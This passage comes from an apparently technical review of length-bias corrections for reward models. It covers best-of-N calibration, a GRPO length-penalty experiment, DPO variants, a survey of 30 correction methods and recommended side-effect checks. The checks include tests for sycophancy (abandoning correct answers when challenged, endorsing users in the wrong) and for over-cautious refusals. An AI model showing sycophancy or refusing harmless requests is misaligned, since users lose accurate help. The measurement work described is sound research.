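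With a finite sample, no measured change is exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the margin of error as zero. Tracking more traits then produces more false alarms. With five independent traits and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

### Calibration under best-of-N sampling

A correction can look much more successful on a test score than it is. In their re-test of local regression under BoN, the average absolute pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

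Within prompts, however, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, all four newer reward models had negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before. Two of the five reward models then selected worse answers, which the pooled correlation had not indicated.

On GSM8K maths problems, calibration pushed the newer models the other way.

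| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After | Accuracy of selected solutions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 66.2% |

The correction introduced a length bias in the four newer models, which had almost none on these problems before. This is probably because the method fits its curve across prompts. Suppose solutions to hard problems average 250 tokens and score two points lower than solutions to easy ones, which average 150. The fitted curve then falls by 0.02 points per token even if the reward model ignores length within each problem. Subtracting the curve adds 0.02 points per token, so a solution gains one point relative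 to a solution to the same problem that is 50 tokens shorter. The opposite could happen on AlpacaEval if prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores.

The largest loss in accuracy, 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B, amounts to about 29 of the 807 test problems. Overcorrection or harmful substitution could have caused it. Lamparth and colleagues can't tell which, because in this experiment they didn't measure other traits of the selected answers or try the correction at partial strength.

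### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

They did measure other traits in a training experiment. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. On TriviaQA the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The "separation" row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence was uninformative.

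| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
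| Correct answers that became wrong when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Training without a penalty did not lower accuracy or raise confidence, so the penalty must have caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong. The sycophancy test in the last row showed no significant change.

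The experiment is better evidence against an excessive length penalty than against one that only cancels length growth. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the penalty of 4 removed all of that growth. At that setting, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy (0.47 to 0.57) still included the original 0.56, though Lamparth and colleagues think four seeds may have been too few to detect a real effect. The harm is clear only with the penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training.

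Overconfidence increased mainly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for 0.04.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as substitution. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already give higher scores to confident answers. Fein and colleagues found direct evidence of that bias in five reward models, including the one used here. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included the hedge.

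This makes the explanation plausible, but the GRPO experiment doesn't confirm it. Nobody checked whether the reward model's scores rose with stated confidence on the trained model's answers, or whether the model had begun to refuse more questions. The penalty could also have damaged recall in some way unrelated to confidence.

BoN can't damage a model in this way because it doesn't change the weights. It can still choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one if both are among the samples. DPO does change the weights, so it could lower accuracy in the same way as GRPO.

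### What is known for DPO

No experiment has tested whether a length correction makes a DPO model more confident or less accurate on questions like these. The theory applies in part, because a DPO model is exactly the KL-regularised solution for its own implicit reward, so that reward can replace the reward model's score in the framework.

What follows depends on where the developer makes the correction:

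- **In the pairs or the loss.** This covers relabelling with a corrected reward model, R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO. A developer can still identify the outcome by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the correction. The impossibility proof doesn't formally apply, although Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold.
- **In the implicit reward after training.** Both theorems apply here, provided that the test scores ignore constants added to every answer to a prompt, as ranking accuracy does. Few developers correct DPO this way.

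R-DPO gives the most reason for concern. If training reached its ideal solution, R-DPO would produce the same policy as subtracting a fixed amount per token from the ordinary DPO model's implicit reward. The GRPO experiment used this kind of penalty. Real DPO training uses a fixed set of pairs and may not reach that solution, so the side effects could be weaker or different.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined Park and colleagues' R-DPO results. On Reddit summaries at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% without a length penalty to about 45% with one. Park and colleagues had called such changes statistically insignificant. With 256 comparisons per model, the difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points if the errors are independent, so an 11-point drop is 2.5 standard errors. That would normally be significant, but this was the largest drop among several settings, each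 with a single training run. GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries could also explain part of the drop.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, including most of the length corrections described earlier, and found that none came with the evidence needed to certify that it had succeeded.

| Evidence | Number of works | Examples |
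|---|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 | R-DPO, local regression, the linear probe |
| Quality rose, but without enough measurement of other traits | 12 | ODIN, FiMi-RM, *RRM*, CROME |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on output quality | 13 | SimPO, SamPO, patterning |

The evidence against local regression and the linear probe comes from the survey's own re-test. The probe lost with only one of the five reward models, so a method's place in the first row doesn't mean it usually fails.

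The first row also includes balancing the training data by length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, yet the resulting PPO policy won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one. On Stack, the policy from the balanced data won 57%.

The survey's standard is demanding, and failing to meet it is not evidence of harm. FiMi-RM's gains, for example, still count, but we don't know whether they came with a side effect that the benchmarks missed, as MMLU missed one in the GRPO experiment. No surveyed work measured confidence in the optimised model's outputs.

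Correcting several biases at once doesn't remove the need to check what else changed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* proposes DIR, a method for diverse biases that simple linear correlations don't capture. The survey lists DIR's outcome as undetermined because the results don't separate the removal of bias from general improvement. Even if a correction removed every targeted bias on the test set, the optimised outputs could still contain some of those biases, as well as any that weren't targeted.

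### Side-effect checks

A developer can run these checks on the stored answers and DPO models from the earlier comparison protocol by comparing outputs with and without the correction. In the GRPO experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty ran from 0.29 to 0.52 even with 1,000 questions per model, so adding training seeds would probably narrow it more than adding questions.

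**Reference policies.** Each of the two or more reference policies recommended earlier needs its own results. Lamparth and colleagues used only one policy in each experiment. Their GRPO runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model with one reward model and one set of prompts, and their BoN re-test used answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models may respond differently.

**Accuracy.** Scoring the model on questions with known answers avoids the length bias of a judge model. The test set should include questions that the model answers in its own words, because multiple-choice accuracy didn't change in the GRPO experiment. If a developer can run only one extra check, this is the best choice, because a fall in accuracy matters whatever caused it.

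**Confidence.** A correction can make stated confidence less useful without changing its average. Suppose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on questions the model gets right and rises from 0.7 to 0.8 on an equal number it gets wrong. The average stays at 0.8, but readers can no longer use confidence to judge which answers to trust. The framework's definitions use only averages, so they would not detect this change, but the separation measure in the GRPO table would.

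One test for sycophancy is to challenge a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it, as in the GRPO experiment. Another is to see whether the model endorses users who are in the wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. The link is only a correlation, and it did not appear reliably when the models gave a separate one-word verdict.

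**Refusals.** A check can only find changes in the traits it measures, and refusals are worth including because they are usually short. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training pairs, its accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. The new weights gave less influence to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Under BoN, CROME raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points at every N tested. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which PPO with a length penalty still led to over-cautious refusals, but the experiment didn't compare how often these occurred with and without the penalty.

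**Scale of the reward.** A correction can change the spread of the scores as well as their order. In one of the paper's numerical examples, removing a trait from the score raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41, because that trait had partly cancelled the others. For the KL-regularised solution, this is equivalent to lowering β by 21%, so optimisation becomes stronger even though the nominal β is the same. A change of scale doesn't affect ranking accuracy, but it does affect soft labels, and it affects PPO unless PPO rescales the rewards. Before using soft labels or PPO, a developer should compare the within-prompt standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, then rescale the corrected scores to match.
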